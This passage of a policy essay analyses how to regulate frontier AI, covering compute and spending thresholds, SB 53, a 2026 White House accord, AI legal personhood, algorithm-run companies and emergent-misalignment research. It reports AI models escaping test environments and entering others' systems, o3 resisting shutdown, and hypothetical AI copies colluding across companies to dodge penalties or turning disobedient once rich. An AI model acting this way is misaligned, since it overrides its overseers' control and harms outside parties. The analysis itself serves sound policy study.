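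### Why model thresholds go out of date

Compute thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding other ways to make models more capable. In September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when given more time, so part of their ability comes from computing done after training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming but, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

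Training compute has also become harder to count. Developers once used about 99 percent of it in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 percent. A regulator has to decide whether to count failed runs and, if a model keeps learning from its customers, all the compute used to serve them. Two states could decide differently, just as American and European rules already differ on distilled models.

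Compute thresholds still have advantages. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that among models of the same type, training compute correlates strongly with ability and is fairly easy to measure. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators could see who was scaling up by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict what the next model could do. These advantages shrink as developers rely less on scale in pretraining.

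A $1 billion spending threshold would also become outdated. If the industry's spending keeps growing, it will cover companies well behind the leaders, and if dangerous abilities become cheap, it will miss companies that have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that it would need updating much less often, and that legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. That seems right, since spending appears in accounts.

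If a law regulated any model that shows a dangerous ability, rather than using a proxy for that ability, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, and the public relies heavily on their tests. A law that regulates companies based on facts about the company avoids this problem because the duties apply whatever the tests find.

### Conduct that no released model reveals

Some risks come from how a developer behaves rather than from any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a hostile state steals it, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to watch for such risks. It might also use a powerful model to trade on financial markets and never offer it to customers.

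Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model can carry out long tasks alone but has no secret information about biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has that information. Testing each model separately could miss the danger, but a regulator examining the whole company might ask who was allowed to connect them.

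Incidents in 2026 made this concern less hypothetical, and rules about companions or hiring software would not have covered any of them. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. A State Department spokesman said that, in another case, an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

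These incidents are good evidence that a developer's duties should extend to testing and internal use. They are weaker evidence that the company, rather than the model, should trigger those duties, because a model trigger can also apply before release. SB 53 covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a large enough model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so its duties can begin before the model is released.

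### Reporting without counting models

A rule that applies to the company avoids much of the problem of deciding what counts as a single AI. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer might report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm. It would have to disclose the same things whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

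They treat model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, the same way. The company could publish one spec for everything or twenty separate ones, as long as an up-to-date spec covered each model it had made available.

Someone still has to decide what makes a gain "substantial", as with SB 53's "substantially modified" models. But this is a better question than whether a fine-tuned model counts as new, because it concerns the danger directly.

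The individuation problem comes back when an authority wants to act on what it has learned. Suppose the developer in the nurse example reports that its weights contain a serious flaw. An order to fix the flaw would have to specify whether it covered the original weights, licensees' copies, the variants licensees have made, or all of these. A company trigger settles when the rules apply and who must comply, but the remedy often still has to identify a particular model or product.

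### SB 53's revenue test

California's SB 53 adds a company test to a model test. Any business that meets the law's compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. But according to the law firm ZwillGen, all frontier developers must publish reports on new and modified models.

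Revenue is a worse measure than research spending for this purpose. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no products for sale could train one of the world's most capable models and stay below $500 million in revenue. The reference to affiliates may close part of this gap. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, in which case whether the full rules apply might depend on who owns how much of the laboratory.

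The table applies three tests to hypothetical companies. The middle column shows the hybrid in which training one large model brings the whole company under the rules.

| Company | $1 billion a year on AI research | One model above 10^26 operations | "Large" under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory spending $3 billion, with one model above 10^26 and little revenue | Covered | Covered | Only if affiliates' revenue lifts the total above $500 million |
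| Technology group spending $2 billion, with $50 billion in revenue and only smaller models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up spending $40 million on a capable model below 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Owner of the nurse app | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also concentrates on how companies run themselves. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

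- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), in training as well as in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is close to the middle of Ball and Ramakrishnan's range, except that nobody can enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

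The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, the White House announced that the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is too early to know whether the audits will find anything or the public will hear about it.

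In practice, the accord covers only companies that sign it. This avoids arguments about thresholds, but it lets companies decide whether to be covered. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon had executives at the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, one of the signatories, reportedly drafted the text.

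Auditors also need standards to audit against. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, says three states have laws about developers' safety frameworks. But ARI argues that no law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks, and it accuses each of the three leading developers of retreating from or working around its own commitments in the past two years. An audit against a company's own standards can show whether the company followed them, but not whether they are adequate.

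### Developers that a company rule misses

A high spending threshold is meant to exclude small developers, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an advantage. It spares start-ups the paperwork and lets a government with few experts concentrate on the leading firms. But the cost of training a model with a given ability falls over time. If it fell by two thirds each year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread this way, and admit that they lack "any very good answer" for risks from models behind the frontier. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly with the help of the best models.

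Smaller companies may not welcome being left out, either. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that critics worry the government is quietly deciding which companies get a head start. When officials deal mainly with the largest developers, those developers have the best chance to shape rules that others may later have to follow.

Publishers of open weights are harder to regulate. A foreign developer that sells access in California could lose its customers there, but one that only posts files online may have no office, staff or money that the state can reach. If the publisher is anonymous, nobody can measure its spending. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that the difficulty of verification sets AI apart from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Even a law that perfectly defined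 a covered company would therefore depend on information that a foreign developer could withhold. Rules about weights have much the same problem, so this is no reason to prefer them. A rule about deployments can still apply to a local company that builds a product on the published file.

Downstream modifiers escape company rules because modifying a model is so cheap. The nurse fine-tune took about 5,600 chip-hours, which at $3 an hour would cost roughly $17,000, far below the $1 billion threshold. A company rule could require the original developer to vet its licensees and pass on warnings, but holding that developer answerable for a system prompt it had never seen would require going back to rules about products.

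### Combining company rules with product rules

None of this defeats the proposal, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want company rules to work alongside other rules. They point to finance, where regulators supervise institutions and consumer protection law also applies. In the nurse example, the original developer could have duties about security, testing and internal use because of its size, while the app's owner could have duties about medical advice because of what it sells. A $40 million start-up would be too small for the duties based on size, but it would still have the duties based on what it sells.

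They are less supportive of broad rules about use, and give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected decisions about services such as banking or opportunities such as jobs. They think it might have covered a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. This is a good objection to the bill's definition of a decision, but a narrow rule against chatbots that pose as nurses would not have this problem.

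Combining the company rule with product rules still leaves a gap. If a small developer releases a capable open model and a criminal runs it privately, the company rule doesn't apply and the criminal would ignore any product rule. Only a check before publication would help in that case, and whether a check is required would have to depend on the model rather than the size of the company.

### Deciding which companies count

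A company trigger does not entirely remove the choice of target, because the law has to say which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion counts only if the company spends it on developing a certain kind of model, so their clause has to describe that kind of model. SB 53 applies its revenue test only after a test of the model. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, so someone would also have to decide which companies those are. Appeals would go to a government supervisor and then the federal courts.

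The boundaries of a company can also be unclear. A developer could divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such evasion, for example by treating businesses under common control as one, and that it would be conspicuous among so few firms. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft, takes a similar approach by defining when one entity controls another through an intermediary. Accounts of which companies signed the accord also differ. Mascellino reports that Elon Musk signed for xAI, while the White House's December statement names SpaceX.

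Still, these questions are easier than deciding whether two personas or two variants are the same AI. Companies file accounts, register their owners and can be questioned under oath, and lawyers have centuries of practice with them. Keeping the description of the technology current is harder. SB 53 assigns this to the California Department of Technology, which must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

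## Proposals for AI legal personhood and AI-run companies

A corporation is easy to identify because a government registers it. It is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, even after its founders have all left. Some lawyers, and the government of Argentina, want to use the same legal device for AI.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law has settled the question, it treats AI systems as objects, like cars or dogs. Only a legal person can be held liable for harm that an object causes.

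Any proposal to change this has to specify which thing would be the person. Suppose the nurse in the earlier example became a legal person. If the person were the fine-tuned weights, the pirate and the other four characters would share her bank account and her debts. If it were the running instance, the app would contain 40,000 persons at once, most of whom would be gone before a court could contact them. If it were the persona, she could survive a change of weights, but anyone who had her prompt could start a second nurse, and it would be unclear which of them owned the money. Most serious proposals avoid all three answers.

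### Anna, Betty and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity, which makes a human answer for each agent's acts, is necessary but not enough. They imagine a legal system that could punish only Walmart when an employee went on a murderous rampage. Walmart might deserve some blame for careless hiring or supervision. But the employee knows what he is planning and can prevent the crime simply by not committing it, so the law needs a way to deter him too.

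They think AI agents are in a similar position. Someone who asks an agent to organise a poetry reading doesn't choose the venue, the guests or what to do when two bookings clash. The agent's goals come from several rounds of training, the system prompt, the request and its stored memories, and no human fully controls how these combine. The argument requires only that an agent pursues goals, notices that breaking the law would make them harder to reach, and adjusts its behaviour. The agent doesn't have to be conscious or afraid of punishment.

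A sanction also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna is willing to confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free, or to give Betty her savings before a court can take them. In that case the law has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

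The twins look the same in both versions, and only their goals differ. For AI, this means that a regulator can't find the right target by counting files or conversations. The seventeen copies of Claude in the home-network story might be one agent or seventeen, depending on their goals. Whether goals belong to the weights or the persona is still an open empirical question. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals. Thick identity requires sorting AIs by their goals, and Arbel and colleagues doubt that an outside observer could do this directly. Their proposal is meant to get the AIs to sort themselves.

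### How an algorithmic corporation would work

The "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AIs run. Forming one would begin much like forming any other company, but the owners would have to disclose their identities. A later sale would take effect only once it was on the public record.

The company would then get a pair of digital keys. One is a secret number for signing messages. The other is public, and anyone can use it to check that a signature came from the holder of the secret key. Web browsers already use this method to check that a bank's website is real. A national registry would list each A-corp's public key, and the owner would give the secret key to an AI manager.

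The manager could do anything the law lets the company do, including spending its money and settling its lawsuits. It could also issue tokens, which are limited permissions that it can later cancel. In the home-network story, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might get a token to approve purchases of up to $100. Before accepting an order, a seller would check the signature and the spending limit. The seller wouldn't need to know how many AIs were involved, or whether the one placing the order was the same one that called the day before.

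An act would be the company's if and only if it had a valid signature. For signed acts, this is stricter than ordinary corporate law, under which Walmart can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside his job. An A-corp could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its instructions, because the subagent wouldn't legally exist.

If something went wrong, investigators would trace the token back to the main key, and then to the A-corp and its owners. The victim could sue the A-corp, and a court could seize its assets, including its computing power. The owners would normally lose no more than their stake, although courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud.

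The legal person would therefore be a registry entry with a key and some assets, rather than any of the options in the nurse example. The AIs behind it could change from minute to minute. This approach handles mixed groups of agents well, since one A-corp could cover Claude, GPT and Qwen models working together.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AIs to register before they take significant actions in public, and require businesses to verify them, because voluntary checks would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. They suggest that a lighter version could begin with fields such as finance and health care.

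### Would AIs sort themselves by their goals?

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from agents' need for resources. Under their "resource constraint thesis", an agent needs resources whatever its goals, above all computing power, without which it can't run. The AI that holds an A-corp's key therefore has a reason to protect the company's assets and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.

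In one example, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. The first holds the key to an A-corp, and the second asks for access. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport, then book one, and give it more freedom only as trust grows. If the first misjudged the second and shared full control, each would rush to spend the money on its own trip, and the company would soon run out of funds and close. Over time, the surviving A-corps would be those whose managers shared a goal, so each would behave like a single agent with something to lose.

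Some of this is plausible whatever one thinks about AI goals, because a company whose agents waste its money will tend to fail. But bankruptcy removes only unprofitable companies, and a company that breaks the law without getting caught can be very profitable. Selection would favour lawful A-corps only if courts caught enough of the unlawful ones.

The threat of losing assets also works only on an agent that will still want them later. An AI manager that has to finish a job tonight and won't remember it tomorrow may have little reason to protect next year's budget. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs that care about their company's future to come to dominate, because their companies will do better. That could happen, but developers and users decide how long an agent runs and what it remembers, and many of them will want agents that do one job and stop.

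Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that a human owner who disliked how an AI was using the company's money could pay it all out as dividends and close the company. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead let a productive AI spend some of the assets on its own aims, as a kind of salary. Without this, an AI whose goals differed from its owner's would have little of its own at stake. A fine would then mainly deter the owner, which is useful but again provides only thin identity.

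The twins cause a more serious difficulty, because an Anna and a Betty can be in different companies. In one of the paper's examples, a copy of Claude discovers that it wants all copies to work together towards certain aims, such as improving the lives of farmed animals. This is useful inside one A-corp, since the copies can trust one another, but the goal also covers copies in other companies.

Suppose copies of one model run 1,000 A-corps for different owners, each with $100,000, and all the copies share a goal. One of them breaks the law, gains $150,000, passes it to the others and then loses its own $100,000 in court. Unless the court could recover the money passed on, the copies would have $50,000 more for their shared goal, so the penalty would deter an AI that cared only about its own company but not one that cared about the goal. To deter the second kind, the law would have to treat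 the 1,000 companies as one agent, which is the judgement that A-corps were meant to make unnecessary. Arbel and colleagues point out that registration fees and start-up capital would discourage an AI from creating endless companies, but they wouldn't help when 1,000 separate customers have each chosen the same model.

There is little direct evidence either way. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. This supports the claim that models respond to incentives described to them, but it doesn't test whether agents with a shared budget would sort themselves by goal. A laboratory could test that fairly cheaply by giving differently instructed agents one account and the power to issue tokens, then recording which agents ended up with control.

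A-corps would still be useful even if the sorting never happened. The registry, the signatures and the disclosed owners would tie an agent's acts to a human, whatever the agent's goals. A government could adopt thin identity without accepting the case for thick identity, which is much weaker.

Some critics think AI-run companies would be dangerous even if they worked. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that they would mostly be useful for crime and should be banned. An AI might also behave well until its company was rich enough for it to stop obeying. Arbel and colleagues reply that assets in a registered company are at least visible and open to seizure, that a lawful way to acquire resources makes unlawful ways less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue. The point about visible, seizable assets is convincing as long as the courts are stronger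 than the company. The point about other A-corps depends on their not sharing the rogue's goals, which is doubtful if the same model runs many of them.

### Duties without property

In *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without making them full legal persons. Developers would design agents to refuse serious illegal acts, even on the orders of the person in charge. O'Keefe and colleagues think this matters most in government, where officials who want to break the law have so far needed help from other people, some of whom refuse.

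An agent under this scheme would have obligations but would not need a bank account or a right to sue. Modern models can read a statute, so nobody would have to translate the law into computer code first. In California, for instance, a law-following model might refuse to play the nurse at all, because state law forbids the app's owner from presenting an AI as a licensed professional.

A duty on AI agents to obey the law mostly avoids the problem of counting them. If a developer trains a model to obey the law, the training affects every copy, and nobody has to decide whether 40,000 conversations amount to one agent. But an agent that breaks the law anyway owns nothing that a court could take, so the remedy has to fall on a company, a user or the product itself. The duty is therefore most useful as a standard for judging how well a developer built the agent and whether a deployer should have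 used it.

### Ships, rivers and legal identity

*Law-Following AI* separates duties from rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, takes this separation much further. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart. Its model is property law, under which someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI could likewise be sued and make contracts without having a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

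The bundle needs what they call an address, a stable way to identify the entity, communicate with it and make it face consequences. This could be an official registration or a cryptographic key. They would give an address to long-running agents that remember past interactions, but not to the general-purpose models underneath. The person they propose is therefore close to a running instance, but it lasts for months or years and keeps its memory.

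Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship whose owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

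Seizing the money seems sensible. Arresting the software, as a court might arrest a ship, is harder to picture because software can be copied. A court that impounded one copy would need to know whether others existed, and a copy elsewhere with the same memories could carry on the business. The account, or the paid access to servers, would be a better target for enforcement than the code.

Alexander and colleagues read the same precedent differently. In their view, an action against a ship or a cargo gives the court power over the property of people who are absent or unknown, but doesn't make the ship or cargo responsible for anything. They cite an 1828 American case in which the defendant was 422 casks of wine. They make a similar point about rivers. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, which Leibo and colleagues present as recognition of the river's place as an ancestor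 of the local Māori. Alexander and colleagues say that the person in such cases is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, and a legislature can abolish that organisation but not the river.

They think this matters because the law has two kinds of person that people often confuse. Fictional persons, such as corporations, exist because the law creates them. The law can give them whatever rights are convenient, ignore their separate status when someone abuses it, and dissolve them. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, exist already, and the law only recognises them. This recognition, called legal identity, brings rights that a state can't simply withdraw, including the right to life and freedom from slavery.

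By this reasoning, an A-corp is not a step towards human-like rights for AI, because a fictional person can't become a non-fictional one. Alexander and colleagues also warn against mixing the two. They blame extreme contradictions in the law on the hybrid status of slaves, who were persons for some legal purposes and objects for others. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, would deliberately design mixed bundles and consider the two-way division outdated.

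The history of slavery is a weaker objection to adjustable bundles than it first appears. Slavery was monstrous because slaves were human beings who already had a claim to full rights. If a bookkeeping agent has no such claim, treating it as a person for contracts and an object for everything else would wrong nobody. The objection is stronger if some future AI does have one, because a legislature used to adjusting the bundle for its own convenience might go on doing so.

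Alexander and colleagues judge the options by how well they would keep the law consistent rather than by whether AIs can suffer. They conclude that systems like today's chatbots should remain objects, but tentatively favour legal identity for some future systems. If people want to marry a humanoid robot or leave it an inheritance, courts that still class it as an object will struggle.

They limit this to systems that are "suitably advanced, suitably individuated", and the second condition is hard to meet. The United Nations defines legal identity by facts such as name, sex, and place and date of birth, and a person's legal identity ends when a death certificate is issued. A robot with one body and one continuous memory could perhaps meet some version of this definition. It is hard to say when or where a language model was born, since a company can load the same weights in three countries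 on the same day.

### Argentina's bill

Argentina has come closest to putting AI-run companies into national law. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the executive's draft, contains two relevant legal forms, the "automated company" and a version of the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which is a group whose rules run as software, often on a blockchain.

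| | Automated company (Article 14) | DAO (Articles 258 to 265) |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Any type of company that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary operation | A company whose organisation or governance essentially depends on a software protocol |
| What is registered | The usual company details, a declaration of automation, and a name that includes "Automatizada" | The promoter, the human representative and the protocol, normally identified by its address and a digital fingerprint of its code |
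| Who pays for harm | The company, from its own assets | The company, from its own assets; the representative only for misconduct such as abuse of powers or breaking the law |

In both cases the legal person is the company, not the AI. The draft law defines a company as one or more persons who contribute something to a business, although newspapers have called the proposal a law for "non-human" companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that human shareholders would be optional. The draft supports this only in that a company's sole member can be another company, so there might be several companies between it and the nearest human.

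A DAO must have at least one human legal representative for acts that require human intervention. It also needs a promoter, who signs the founding document and sets up the organisation. Stanciuc correctly says that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Under Article 262, however, that liability covers only the obligations taken on to create and register the DAO, and it ends when registration is complete. If the software ruined a customer a year after registration, the customer would have no claim against the promoter on that basis.

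The DAO rules come closer than the other proposals to registering the software itself. The code's digital fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single character, and the DAO must register a replacement protocol within 30 days. But the protocol may contain only the DAO's rules. If it passes decisions to a language model that another company hosts, that model could change completely without changing the registered fingerprint.

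The draft's test for an automated company also looks easy to avoid. A business that hired a part-time clerk for its everyday work could argue that it needed staff, and so drop "Automatizada" from its name. It would still have to pay for harm its agents caused, as any company would, but customers would lose the warning in the name.

The A-corp's inventors like the principle of the Argentine bill but dislike its details. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, calls Article 14 "a label, not a leash" because it has no registries, keys or disclosure of the ultimate owners. This is slightly unfair, since the draft does provide for a free public company register that lists the founding members' names. But the register would not connect a particular agent to a particular company, so someone whose account an unknown agent had emptied would still not know which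 company to look up.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to any corporate personhood for AI, warning that it would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. The A-corp's inventors reply that agents are entering those systems anyway and that registered ones are easier to control. This is a fair defense of A-corps but a weaker one of the Argentine bill, which the inventors themselves say leaves out most of the controls.

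Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him as saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. The objections at the hearing concerned liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the governing party restarted the committee debate (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies, but it puts human responsibility in its title and includes rules on identifying the real owners.

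### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho law bars personhood for AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from the general definition of "person" in its statutes. Utah's H.B. 249, from 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather, among other things. This list suggests that legislators were thinking about rivers like the Whanganui at least as much as about AI.

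These laws deny personhood to "artificial intelligence" in general. They don't have to distinguish weights from instances or personas, because the ban covers all three. A law that granted personhood would have to specify which of these it applied to.

Laws that deny AI legal personhood probably don't prevent AI-run companies. An A-corp would make the company a legal person without changing the AI's own legal status. Arbel and colleagues note that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), and American states generally let companies from other states do business unless a state law forbids it. A state that wanted to stop AI-run companies would have to regulate who may manage a company. Delaware, where many large American firms are registered, already requires corporate directors to be natural persons.

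Ohio's H.B. 469, as introduced in 2025, is aimed more directly at control. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers or directors, and leave responsibility for harm with humans. That would block the A-corp. The declaration about sentience is odd, since a legislature can decide the legal consequences of sentience but not whether a machine is sentient. The rest of the bill doesn't depend on it. Denying AI systems personhood also doesn't rule out protecting them. Alexander and colleagues point out that legislatures have passed animal welfare laws even though animals are objects in law.

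### Swarms and the off switch

Individual rights are hard to give to an AI that can copy itself. Suppose a future model had legal identity and started seventeen copies to speed up a home network. If each copy were a person, the household would gain seventeen legal persons in a second, each entitled to a hearing before anyone switched it off. An AI could also make more copies to get more votes or welfare payments. If all eighteen were one person, copying would not increase the number of persons, but every copy would be guilty of a crime committed by any of them, even copies that had tried to prevent it. Hoel and Aguirre also discuss swarms in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), which argues against AI rights.

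A supporter of legal identity could reply that a swarm isn't "suitably individuated" and so wouldn't qualify. That would exclude the worst cases, but a system can start copying itself after it qualifies. The law would then need either a rule about which copy kept the rights or a limit on copying, which would severely restrict something the law had recognised as a person.

Shutdown is a more immediate worry, because most of the remedies in earlier sections involve switching something off. These remedies don't conflict with treating an AI as a fictional person, since a court can dissolve a company and nobody would call it a killing. Arbel and colleagues propose to define an AI's survival as the continuation of its A-corp, so ending one instance of Claude would not count as a shutdown while its A-corp continued. They admit that an instance might also care about its own existence, and that the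 definition would not then stop it from resisting.

Legal identity creates a conflict because it includes a right to life. Alexander and Simon replied in October 2026 that a reversible suspension is compatible with rights, provided somebody stores the AI's weights and state. Human law has no real equivalent, because nobody can pause a person for a year and restart them unharmed.

Storage would be cheap. One two-terabyte copy of a trillion-parameter model would serve every instance. If the state of a conversation is essentially its transcript, at perhaps 100 kilobytes each, all 40,000 of the nurse app's conversations would fit into four gigabytes. Agents with large memories would need more. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because a user may have a right to have a transcript deleted. If so, somebody would have to choose between the user's right to erase the conversation and the instance's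 right to resume it.

It also matters whether anyone has to restart a suspended AI, because a suspension that never ends is in practice the same as deletion. Human prisoners get reasons, a time limit and a chance to appeal. A suspended AI with legal identity would presumably need something similar, along with someone to appeal on its behalf. A regulator could accept those conditions and still stop a dangerous system at once, as safety requires in an emergency.

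A separate question is whether promising to store AIs would make them easier to switch off. In Palisade Research's experiments, OpenAI's o3 resisted less when its instructions were to allow "the machine" to be shut down rather than "yourself". Arbel and colleagues argue that preserving an AI will reassure it only if what is preserved shares its goals. An agent that cared about its current task might not be reassured by having its weights stored. It might not care about its transcript either if being suspended meant missing the deadline.

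## Whether behaviour follows the weights, the fine-tuning or the persona

An authority investigating the nurse app could test the original weights, the fine-tuned variant, the app with its system prompt, or the nurse persona in the middle of a long conversation. Testing all of them would be slow and expensive, so it matters how far a result for one carries over to the others. Experiments since 2025 don't support the view that behaviour comes entirely from the original weights, which would let one good test of the developer's model cover every product built on it. Nor do they support the view that behaviour comes entirely from the persona, which would make that test nearly worthless.

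### Six thousand examples of bad code

In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't requested and the answer didn't mention. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way.

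Fine-tuning on wrong answers about other subjects can cause broad misalignment, as fine-tuning on bad code can. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested the resulting models on 44 unrelated prompts. All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In health, the effect appeared when only a quarter of the answers were wrong.

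The nurse app's owner could therefore have caused something like this by accident, with a batch of careless medical dialogues. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of about 500 tokens each takes about 2×10^19 operations, less than a three-millionth of the European Commission's one-third threshold.

A regulator who has tested only the developer's weights can't assume the result holds for a variant, however small the change. But the size of fine-tuning's effect varies a good deal from model to model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a general benchmark by 13.4. It also cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment in all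 four model families it tested, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen series.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.60), although they may have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. If the pattern holds, a good alignment score for the original model is weak evidence that its fine-tuned variants are also well aligned.

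The original model is still worth examining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer might be able to use this to warn licensees which subjects are most likely to produce misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Someone would still have to test the variant, because the warning would only be a forecast.

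### Variants that pass the standard test

Testing the variant's weights may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1 percent by training it further on 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5 percent with a similar amount of correct health advice. This seemed promising for regulators, because a small amount of retraining is easier to order than a recall.

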